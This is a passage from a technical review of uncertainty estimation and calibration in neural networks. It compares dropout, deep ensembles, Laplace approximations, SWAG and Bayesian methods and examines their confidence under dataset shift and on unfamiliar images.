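Gal and Ghahramani justify the method by interpreting dropout as a form of variational inference. They treat each pattern of zeros as a sample from a distribution over the weights. They then show that training with dropout and weight decay approximately minimizes the KL divergence between this distribution and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts a distribution directly over functions.

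In one test, Gal and Ghahramani used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa, Hawaii. Far beyond the training period, a network with ordinary dropout predicted an absurd value with no indication of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout also predicted an absurd value, but with a wide range of uncertainty. The width of the range depended on the network's design. For a network with a different activation function, they plotted eight standard deviations instead of two so that readers could see the range.

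In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell object that any sensible approximation to the posterior must depend on the training data, whereas engineers often fix the dropout rate in advance. For example, if dropout keeps each unit with probability 0.9, a connection of weight $m$ from one of those units has mean 0.9$m$ and standard deviation 0.3$m$. The standard deviation is one third of the mean whether the network learned from a thousand images or a billion, while a true posterior would normally narrow with more data. Training can make the network's output less sensitive to this noise, and a later variant, concrete dropout, learns the rates from the data, so the objection applies most strongly to fixed rates.

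### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed a simpler method. They train several networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different random order of images, then average the networks' probabilities. They recommend five networks by default.

Classical ensembles often give each member a random resample of the data, but this made the neural networks worse. A resample of the same size contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and deep networks benefit from seeing all of them. Random starting weights made the members different enough.

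On ImageNet, adding members improved both accuracy and NLL, but with diminishing returns:

| Networks | Error rate | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

An ensemble of five networks gave almost 90% of the improvement in NLL that ten networks gave. On two digit-image datasets, ensembles also had lower error rates, NLL and Brier scores than Monte Carlo dropout with the same number of forward passes.

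The main weakness is that five networks take five times as much training, memory and computation per prediction as one. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest training a single smaller model to reproduce the ensemble's predictions when memory is limited.

Averaging also tends to lower confidence. The top probability of an average cannot exceed the average of the members' top probabilities, and it is lower whenever the members prefer different classes. If one member gives 0.9 to "bag" and 0.1 to "pedestrian", and another gives the reverse, the average gives 0.5 to each. This helps if the members are overconfident. But if they are calibrated or underconfident, as many recent image classifiers are, the ensemble may be more underconfident than its members, especially as it is usually more accurate. Temperature scaling can correct this afterwards.

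### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from a network that engineers have already trained and estimates how far its weights could move without fitting the data much worse. It treats the training loss $L$ near the final weights $\hat{w}$ as a bowl:

$$L(w) \approx L(\hat{w}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - \hat{w})^\top H\,(w - \hat{w})$$

The Hessian $H$ is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The posterior is approximately a Gaussian centred on $\hat{w}$ with covariance $H^{-1}$. If the loss has a curvature of 100 along one weight, the weight's standard deviation is 0.1, whereas a curvature of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1 because the data constrain the weight less.

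The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so a network with 10 million weights would have a Hessian with 100 trillion entries. Daxberger and colleagues describe two main ways to reduce this number. The first applies the method only to the last layer and keeps the other weights fixed. A last layer that maps 512 features to 10 classes has 5,120 weights, excluding biases, so its Hessian has about 26 million entries. The second is an approximation called KFAC, which builds each layer's table from two much smaller ones. For this last layer, the two smaller tables have 512² and 10² entries, or about 262,000 in total. Keeping only the Hessian's diagonal takes even less memory, but it performed significantly worse than KFAC in their tests.

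A Gaussian distribution over the weights gives each image an approximately Gaussian distribution over its logits. With two classes and a logit of mean $m$ and variance $v$, a standard approximation to the averaged probability is

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A mean logit of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 if the variance is 0, 0.87 if it is 4 and 0.71 if it is 25. The square root acts as a temperature that depends on the image. It is never below 1, so in a two-class problem the correction can only lower confidence.

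Daxberger and colleagues found that, for already trained networks, treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain usually worked better than treating all the weights this way. On two standard image datasets, the last-layer version had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the methods compared and kept the original network's accuracy. It added almost no time to training and prediction, while deep ensembles and variational inference took two to five times as long as a single network. The method requires choosing the prior variance, which affects how much confidence falls, so part of its success may come from fitting this one number, as in temperature scaling.

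Its main weakness is that it describes only the area around one peak. The last-layer version also depends on the earlier layers' features being right. If those layers represent an unfamiliar object the same way as a plastic bag, the last layer cannot distinguish the two.

### SWAG

Maddox and colleagues instead estimate the Gaussian from the path that the weights take during training. Their method, SWAG, takes a trained network and continues training at a constant, fairly high learning rate, so the weights keep moving around a region of good solutions. It records the weights at regular intervals, usually once per pass through the data. The average of these records becomes the Gaussian's mean, and their variation gives the covariance:

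$$\Sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\bigr)$$

The diagonal part contains the variance of each weight. The low-rank part uses the last $K$ records to capture directions in which many weights moved together, so SWAG avoids some of the error of treating weights as independent.

For a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, SWAG had an NLL of 0.660, compared with 0.692 for an ordinary ensemble of three networks and 0.648 for an ensemble of five. SWAG came close to the ensemble of five with about a fifth of the training computation. An ensemble of three SWAG models did best, at 0.618, which suggests that exploring one region thoroughly and visiting several regions have separate benefits.

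Prediction takes more computation. Maddox and colleagues sampled 30 networks per prediction and recalculated the batch normalization statistics for each. Daxberger and colleagues found that prediction took more than ten times as long as with a single network, so the ensemble of five may need less computation overall for a system that makes many predictions.

Maddox and colleagues also expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in most directions, because the training path covers only a small part of the space of possible weights and a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the path.

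### Uncertainty from a single pass

Liu, Lin and colleagues introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) in 2020. It avoids repeated runs by changing what a single network outputs. SNGP limits how much each hidden layer can distort distances, so that inputs far from the training data tend to stay far from it in the network's features. It also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with that distance. SNGP requires training the network this way from the start or fine-tuning it, and it relies on distance being a good indicator of uncertainty, which may fail when a small visible difference changes the right answer.

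Evidential learning, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir proposed for classifiers in 2018, trains the network to output a distribution over the class probabilities. The network gives each class a positive number $\alpha_k$, which works like a count of supporting observations. The predicted probability of a class is its $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum over all classes. With two classes, the counts (9, 1) and (90, 10) both give "bag" a probability of 0.9, but the second pair represents ten times as much evidence. The total count is supposed to be low for unfamiliar images.

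In 2022, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman criticized this approach on the grounds that minimizing such losses does not make the network report its uncertainty faithfully. A training label shows which class was right, but nothing shows how much evidence the network should claim. Suppose 90% of the images that look a certain way are bags. The average loss for each output depends on how the loss treats the distribution:

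| Output | Average of the logs | Log of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Counts (9, 1) | 0.383 | 0.325 |
| Counts (90, 10) | 0.330 | 0.325 |
| Exactly 0.9, no spread | 0.325 | 0.325 |

If the loss averages the logs, it always favours higher evidence counts, even when the network has seen few such images. HIB's loss has the same bias towards narrow distributions. If the loss takes the log of the average, the total count makes no difference. A penalty can keep the counts low, but then the reported uncertainty depends on the engineer's choice of penalty. Evidential scores may still rank images usefully, but their size is hard to interpret as a degree of ignorance.

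### Separating disagreement from ambiguity

An average over several networks does not show whether they agreed. Entropy can separate the two cases. For $M$ members with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average $\bar{p}$,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar{p})}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

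Suppose two members give "bag" and "pedestrian" the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5). Two members that both answer (0.5, 0.5) have the same average, but the entropies, in natural units called nats, separate the pairs:

| Members | Total | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

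Researchers usually treat the average entropy of the members' predictions as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between members as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. When members disagree, more training images might settle which one is right. When they all predict similar, high-entropy distributions, they agree that the image is ambiguous. To find images on which their networks disagreed, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues summed, rather than averaged, the KL divergences from each member's prediction to the ensemble's mean prediction.

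Disagreement between ensemble members doesn't reveal ignorance they share. If both members give an unfamiliar animal a 99% probability of being a bag, their disagreement is zero. This can easily happen because the members usually have the same design and training data.

The two parts are also hard to separate because their estimates often rise and fall together, as they did in experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues. Softmax may be partly responsible. Suppose two members' logits always differ by 2. If the logits are 4 and 6, the probabilities are 0.982 and 0.998, the average member entropy is 0.054 and the disagreement is 0.003. If the logits are −1 and 1, the average member entropy is 0.582 and the disagreement is 0.111. Both parts rise as the image becomes more ambiguous, even though the gap between the logits stays the same. An engineer choosing which images to collect for further training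 may therefore get nearly the same list from either score.

### How close the approximations come to the true posterior

Most tests of these methods measure accuracy or calibration, neither of which shows whether a method approximates the posterior. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to build a reference for comparison. HMC treats the network's weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose low points are weights that fit the data well. After each long slide, the particle's position becomes a new sample. Given unlimited time, the samples follow the true posterior.

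Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on 512 specialized processors, using a 20-layer ResNet and about 41,000 small training photographs from CIFAR-10. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step used every training image. The three runs together produced 720 usable samples and took as much computation as over 60 million ordinary passes through the data. The researchers intended HMC as a measuring tool, not as a method for practical use.

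They compared cheaper methods with HMC in two ways. Agreement is the share of test images on which both methods choose the same class. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between their class probabilities, averaged over the images, so lower is better. The HMC row compares one run with the other two:

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
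| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Single ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| SGHMC with cyclical learning rate | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |

SGLD and SGHMC are sampling methods that save time by using a small random batch of images at each step. They were the closest to HMC. The deep ensemble was further away, but clearly closer than variational inference.

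This result is relevant to whether ensembles are Bayesian. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their ensemble method non-Bayesian, arguing that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate models is right and uses the data to find it, while an ensemble combines several models and may do better when none is right. An ensemble also gives every member the same weight, whatever its posterior probability. Izmailov and colleagues instead judge a method by how well it approximates the predictive integral, and by that standard ensembles did better than a method widely considered Bayesian. *Looking at the posterior*, a 2022 study of accuracy and uncertainty, uses deep ensembles to approximate this integral. The image comparison did not include dropout, the Laplace approximation or SWAG, so it cannot settle the dispute about dropout.

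A closer match to the posterior did not guarantee better calibration. The deep ensemble and variational inference were the best calibrated, although the sampling methods matched HMC more closely. The single network was strongly overconfident, while HMC and all the approximations tended to be underconfident. HMC was less robust to corrupted images than the deep ensemble.

Individual HMC samples were often very confident. For some test images, the probability they gave the true class alternated between near 1 and near 0. Averaging these predictions can still produce a reasonable confidence, and the entropy split would count most of the uncertainty as disagreement between samples.

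The reference is itself limited because some of the weights had clearly not settled into a common distribution, though the runs gave similar predictions for most images. Izmailov and colleagues also trained without the altered copies of images, such as flipped or cropped versions, that engineers normally use to improve accuracy.

### The cold posterior effect

A year before the HMC study, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had questioned whether the true posterior was worth approximating. They raised it to a power:

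$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \bigl(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T}$$

This temperature reshapes the distribution over weights, unlike the one in temperature scaling, which divides the logits. Setting $T = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior. Lowering $T$ below 1 makes the posterior "cold", meaning more concentrated on its peaks, and at $T = 0$ only the highest peaks remain.

For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single network trained in the usual way. Accuracy, NLL, Brier score and ECE all improved substantially at temperatures below 0.1. Even at $T = 0.0001$, the averaged predictions were better than those of both the ordinary posterior and the single network. A second network, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

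This is a problem for the Bayesian argument. Apart from its effect on the prior, a temperature of 0.1 amounts to counting every training example ten times. If the prior and likelihood were right, overcounting the data should not help. Wenzel and colleagues also found that earlier researchers had cooled their posteriors, in some cases by accident. Researchers using variational inference had often reduced the weight of the KL term, sometimes to as little as 0.00001, which has a similar effect.

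Wenzel and colleagues considered errors in the sampling, the prior and the likelihood as possible causes. They tested their sampler on artificial data generated by a network with weights drawn from the prior. Its results agreed closely with those of HMC, and $T = 1$ gave the best predictions. This makes a faulty sampler a less likely explanation, although sampling may be easier with artificial data than with photographs.

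Izmailov and colleagues trace the effect largely to data augmentation, the use of altered copies of the training images. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. With augmentation, the network trains on many versions of each image, but the likelihood still counts them as one observation. Lowering the temperature may partly make up for this. In their own HMC experiments without augmentation, the ordinary posterior was more accurate than both a single network and a deep ensemble.

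The results for film reviews conflict more directly. Izmailov and colleagues used the same network design and found that $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and NLL of the temperatures they tried, while colder posteriors slightly improved ECE. The two teams used different samplers, which may explain the difference. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) examines whether a prior that favours confident predictions could have the same effect as a cold posterior without changing Bayes' rule.

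Engineers can choose the temperature on held-out data without settling this dispute, but the calibration then comes partly from that tuning and not from the Bayesian argument alone.

### Large pretrained models

Training five copies of a large pretrained model takes more compute than most engineers have, so recent work treats only a small part of the model as uncertain. The last layer is a natural choice. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) points out that, for networks that predict a quantity, the posterior over the last layer has an exact formula, unlike the posterior over all the weights. Classifiers still need an approximation such as Laplace, even for the last layer.

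Daxberger and colleagues applied the last-layer Laplace approximation to pretrained image and text models, including DistilBERT, a compact language transformer. The resulting models were much better calibrated than the originals, but only about as well calibrated as those using temperature scaling or deep ensembles. Fitting a single temperature may therefore be enough for an engineer who needs only a calibrated probability. The Laplace approximation also gives a separate uncertainty for each input, which can help in choosing new data to label.

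*laplax* (2025) provides software for adding Laplace approximations to trained networks written in the machine learning library JAX. The software makes the approximations easier to test on new models, but is not itself evidence that the approximations are calibrated.

Low-rank versions use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models. LoRA keeps the original weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-8 update to it has only 65,536. In 2023, Yang and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to these added weights and reported better calibration in fine-tuned language models. In 2025, Samplawski and colleagues introduced ScalaBL, a variational method that puts the distribution in a much smaller space and uses the LoRA matrices to turn each sample into a change to the model's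 weights. It needs only about 1,000 additional parameters.

Placing a distribution over only the added weights limits which uncertainty these methods can represent. The distribution captures the uncertainty about the added weights that remains after fine-tuning, but every sampled model shares the same pretrained weights. If the pretrained weights misrepresent a kind of image or text, all the sampled models may make the same mistake with high confidence.

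## Confidence on corrupted, shifted and unfamiliar images

Most calibration tests use images collected in the same way as the training images, but a neural network that processes images from a car's camera will also receive other kinds. A pedestrian in fog belongs to a class in the training data but looks different from the training examples. A kangaroo may belong to no class in that data. Someone may also alter a road sign to mislead the network.

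Calibration works differently in these situations. In fog, the network is sometimes right, so its confidence can still match its accuracy. Every answer it gives for the kangaroo is wrong, so it is more useful to test whether its uncertainty separates such images from familiar ones. When someone alters images on purpose, the error rate depends on how hard that person tries, so there is no fixed accuracy for the confidence to match.

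### Known classes that look different

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. This gave 80 variants of each test set. The next table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) over these variants. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the variants exceeded.

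| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
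| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Accuracy and calibration got worse with stronger distortion for every method, but ensembles held up best. On ImageNet, the upper quartile of the ensemble's calibration error (0.053) was below the ordinary network's lower quartile (0.057). Ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ones. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals under medium or strong distortion, so extra weights alone do not explain the ensembles' advantage.

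The best method depended on the dataset. Variational inference over all the weights did best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get working on ImageNet. Results on digits were therefore a poor guide to larger problems.

### Why a temperature fitted on clean images stops working

Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on clean and slightly distorted images, but the ECE rose sharply as the distortion increased. The fitted temperature corrects for the network's overconfidence on the held-out images, and the amount of overconfidence changes with the distortion.

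Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and on clear images its answers are right 88% of the time when the logits differ by 4. Without correction, its confidence would be 0.98. A temperature of 2 reduces the difference to 2 and the confidence to 0.88, which matches the accuracy. In fog, answers with the same original logit difference might be right only 70% of the time. The correct temperature would then be about 4.7, but the system still uses 2, so its confidence remains 0.88.

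An ensemble can become less confident on a foggy image because its members may start to disagree. Temperature scaling with a single temperature gives a foggy image and a clear one the same confidence if their logits are the same.

Temperature scaling still did better than the uncorrected network on most distorted images, but not in a test of predicting clicks on advertisements. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift in that test by replacing some of the input categories with random ones, and temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

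### Newer and larger networks

Two years later, Minderer and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 distortions to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. Calibration error again generally rose with the strength of the distortion, but much more slowly for two newer families, ViT and MLP-Mixer, than for the others, both before and after temperature scaling. They concluded that for these two families, the loss of accuracy was probably a bigger practical problem than the loss of calibration.

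Larger networks were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images, but in most families they were better calibrated on strongly distorted images.

Minderer and colleagues also tested three sets of real images: a new ImageNet test set, drawings and other artistic renditions, and photographs that were difficult for an older ResNet. More accurate networks tended to be better calibrated on these sets. Networks with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ordinary ImageNet images generally had the best combinations here too.

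This seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues, who found that better calibration on familiar data does not usually carry over to shifted data, but the two studies compared different things. Ovadia and colleagues mainly compared ways of estimating uncertainty while keeping the network design the same. Temperature scaling, for example, can greatly improve calibration on clean images without changing what the network has learned about blurred ones. Minderer and colleagues compared families of networks, which also learn different features. A family whose features remain useful when images are blurred could be well calibrated on both clean and blurred images.

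The results on size are harder to reconcile, since doubling the number of filters did not help in the earlier study. The range of sizes may explain part of the difference, because the largest network in one later family had over 30 times as many parameters as the smallest. Most of the later networks were also pretrained on very large image collections before fine-tuning. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of calibration against human disagreement, cites work by Wiles and colleagues in which larger models and larger pretraining collections tended to improve both accuracy and calibration on shifted data.

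### Networks that start underconfident

An underconfident network can look better calibrated as its images get worse. Suppose a network is right on 86% of clear images with an average confidence of 77%. In fog, its accuracy falls to 70% and its average confidence to 68%, so the gap shrinks from nine points to two. This happens because accuracy fell more than confidence, not because the network became better at judging its answers.

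Minderer and colleagues described this effect in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the family trained with label smoothing. After temperature scaling removed the initial underconfidence, its calibration error rose with distortion, as the other families' did.

Hekler and colleagues found the same pattern in ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. These networks' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original one, while the older networks' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

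Recalibration can then do harm. In the example above, correcting the underconfidence on clear images requires a temperature below 1, which might raise the average confidence in fog from 68% to 78% and widen the gap there from two points to eight. On ImageNet-C, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest strength of distortion and by 0.034 at the highest. An engineer therefore has to decide whether clear or distorted images matter more, since the same temperature cannot suit both.

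The newer networks also lost this apparent robustness when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned them on photographs of skin lesions. Calibration error again rose with classification error for every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The researchers conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from training, particularly pretraining on many similar images, rather than the architecture. This fits the evidence, although they did not vary pretraining separately.

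### Foundation models on real shifts

Researchers can control the strength of artificial distortions, but a hospital's new scanner may change images in other ways. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied eight tasks with real shifts, including mammograms from different scanners, tissue samples with different staining, and photographs from new locations. They trained 420 models, some from scratch and others by fine-tuning foundation models such as DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP.

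The fine-tuned foundation models were consistently better calibrated than the networks trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. This supports the suggestion that pretraining helps, and extends it to medical tasks. It is also consistent with the result on skin lesions, because a foundation model can lose calibration under shift and still be better calibrated than a network trained from scratch.

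Ensembling improved calibration under shift with every correction method tested, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall. Calibrating each member before averaging worked better than calibrating the average. A plausible reason is that averaging lowers confidence, which offsets some of the overconfidence that shift causes, and calibrating the average on familiar images would remove this benefit. More generally, improving calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar images.

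*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* reports that its two added loss terms also improved calibration on four shifted versions of ImageNet, for the classes used in tuning.

### Recalibrating without labels

Engineers could fit a new temperature if they had enough labelled images from the new conditions, but they often have only unlabelled images or none.

One approach for a single network is to add some unrelated images to the held-out set. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, which belonged to none of the classes in any task. This was the most effective strategy for single models under shift, whichever correction method they used. No class is correct for a texture, so adding them probably pushes the correction towards lower confidence on unfamiliar images.

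Some methods choose a temperature for each image. Density-aware calibration (Tomani and colleagues, 2023) measures how far an image's features are from those of its nearest neighbours in the training data and adjusts the temperature accordingly. Energy-based calibration (Kim and Kwon, 2024) calculates the temperature from the overall size of the logits and uses unrelated images to fit the relation. Roschewitz and colleagues gave the same unrelated images to simpler methods and found that the newer methods were not necessarily much better. Much of the benefit of energy-based calibration may therefore come from the extra images.

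Other methods use unlabelled images from the new conditions to estimate how accurate the network is there. An engineer could then match average confidence to that estimate, as in expectation consistency. But if the estimate is 80% and the true accuracy is 65%, the corrected network will be overconfident by 15 points on average. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) acknowledges that its own label-free method, which corrects networks that process graphs, depends on the accuracy estimate in this way. The problem is serious because confidence-based accuracy estimates get worse under natural shift, as *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* notes, citing Guillory and colleagues.

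The correction is easier when only the mix of classes has changed. If $p_s(y)$ is the frequency of class $y$ in the old conditions and $p_t(y)$ is its frequency in the new ones, Bayes' rule gives

$$p_t(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_s(y \mid x)\,\frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}$$

Suppose 10% of the shapes in the original data were pedestrians, but 40% are pedestrians outside a school. If the network gives a shape a 20% probability of being a pedestrian, the corrected probability is 60%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) estimates the new class frequencies without labels. The method requires the original probabilities to be calibrated and each class to look the same as before, so it cannot correct for fog.

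*Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) describes a related correction for detectors of AI-generated images, which adjusts the logits by a single number. Its label-free version chooses that number from the distribution of the logits. The correction is meant to put the boundary between real and generated images in the right place, which can improve accuracy without making every probability match the observed frequency.

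### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, become more confident as an input gets less like their training data.

A ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network made of ReLUs and linear layers divides the input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input.

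Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so once the line leaves a region it cannot return. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, each logit has the form

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, r_k + c_k$$

where the growth rate $r_k$ and the constant $c_k$ depend on the class. Unless two classes tie for the highest growth rate, the fastest-growing logit pulls ahead of the others without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1. Hein and colleagues show that this happens for almost every input under a mild condition on the network.

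Suppose the logits are $0.5\alpha + 1$ for "bag" and $0.3\alpha + 2$ for "pedestrian":

| $\alpha$ | Bag logit | Pedestrian logit | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | Pedestrian | 0.69 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Tie | 0.50 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | Bag | 0.73 |
| 20 | 11 | 8 | Bag | 0.95 |
| 50 | 26 | 17 | Bag | 0.9999 |

The network has learned nothing about inputs at $\alpha = 50$, but it classifies them as bags with a confidence close to 1. Temperature scaling only shifts this overconfidence to larger $\alpha$. With a temperature of 2, the confidence still exceeds 0.9999 by $\alpha = 100$.

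The theorem is limited for images because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a photograph multiplied by ever larger numbers stops being a valid image. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixels back to the valid range. For ordinary networks on four image collections, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still received a confidence above 95%. Networks can therefore be overconfident on valid images, although these images look like noise and a camera would rarely produce them.

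The theorem also doesn't cover many newer networks, such as ViT and ConvNeXt. These use smoother activation functions than ReLU and rescale their internal signals for each image, so their logits don't necessarily grow this way. They can still be overconfident on unfamiliar images for other reasons.

### What Bayesian and distance-aware last layers change

A Bayesian last layer limits this growth because the uncertainty about the logits grows too. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) analyses two-class networks with a Gaussian distribution over the weights. Far from the data, both the mean difference between the logits and its standard deviation grow in proportion to $\alpha$. The averaged probability depends on roughly the mean divided by the standard deviation, so $\alpha$ cancels and the confidence levels off below 1.

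In the bag example, the difference between the logits is $0.2\alpha - 1$. As $\alpha$ grows, the confidence approaches 0.96 if the standard deviation of this difference is $0.1\alpha$, and 0.74 if it is $0.3\alpha$. The limit depends on how uncertain the engineer makes the weights and need not be close to 0.5. Kristiadi and colleagues also show that, with the Laplace approximation, widening the prior lowers confidence even near the training data, so a very wide prior makes the network underconfident on familiar images.

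Their proof requires a distribution over only the last layer, which suggests that a small amount of Bayesian inference is enough. However, the last-layer methods that Ovadia and colleagues tested did no better than the ordinary network on distorted CIFAR-10 images. Those methods used dropout and variational inference, not the Laplace approximation. The results also differ because the theorem concerns inputs far from all the data, whereas a blurred photograph may produce features close to those of a familiar class, which a last layer cannot correct.

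*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that an ordinary classifier mainly measures how far an input is from the boundary between classes. A classifier trained on bags and pedestrians could therefore give a kangaroo high confidence because it is far from that boundary, even though it is also far from every training image. Distance-aware methods such as SNGP address this by trying to preserve distances in the earlier layers. SNGP uses both the distance from the boundary and the distance from the training data. The paper considers them equally important, since an ambiguous image can be close to the training data and still deserve low confidence.

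### Classes the network never saw

Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing inputs unlike the training data, here images of unseen classes. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC on a mixture of known and unseen classes. Even high confidence can be unreliable on such a mixture. Ovadia and colleagues tested networks on DNA from both known and unseen bacteria, and with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

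Hein and colleagues tried to lower confidence on unfamiliar images by training networks on random noise as well as photographs. One version trained on the noise directly. A stronger version first altered the noise to make the network as confident as possible. Both learned to spread their probability evenly over the ten CIFAR-10 classes when shown noise, which gives a confidence of 0.1. Their average confidence on other images was:

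| Images | Ordinary training | Noise | Altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Test images altered to mislead | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

Training on noise greatly reduced confidence on house numbers but barely changed it on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10's but show different objects. Researchers call such similar but unseen classes "near" and very different images "far". *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for these methods, reports that near classes are often much harder to detect than far ones.

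More recent results show the same gap. *OODD* (2025), which updates a dictionary of examples as it processes test images, reached an AUROC of 93.6% on far images with a CIFAR-100 network, compared with 82.4% for the next best method. The scores of near and familiar images still overlapped considerably. In *AOE* (2026), four earlier methods scored only 75% to 78% when a CIFAR-100 network had to detect images from CIFAR-10. One of them, which trains on examples of unfamiliar images, scored 99.9% on Tiny ImageNet, possibly because its training examples resembled the test images.

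AUROC can also make a detector look more useful than it is. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) describes another common measure, FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar images that a system accepts when it is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network above had an AUROC of 86% on CIFAR-100, but its FPR@95 was 71.5%, so at that threshold it accepted most of the unfamiliar images.

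Large pretrained models have made some of these tests much easier. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses features from DINOv2 and DINOv3 without retraining the models. It measures how far each image's features are from the centre of the familiar data, relative to how much the familiar data vary in that direction. The average AUROC over nine comparisons was 0.984 for a small DINOv3 model and 0.994 for a large one. Most scores were already above 0.99, so much of the improvement came from one difficult comparison, where the AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.970.

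These results are strong, but the unseen classes may not be new to the pretrained model. For example, it may have learned from many pictures of kangaroos before an engineer used its features to detect kangaroos as unfamiliar. A high score therefore does not guarantee that it would detect an object that was also missing from its pretraining data.

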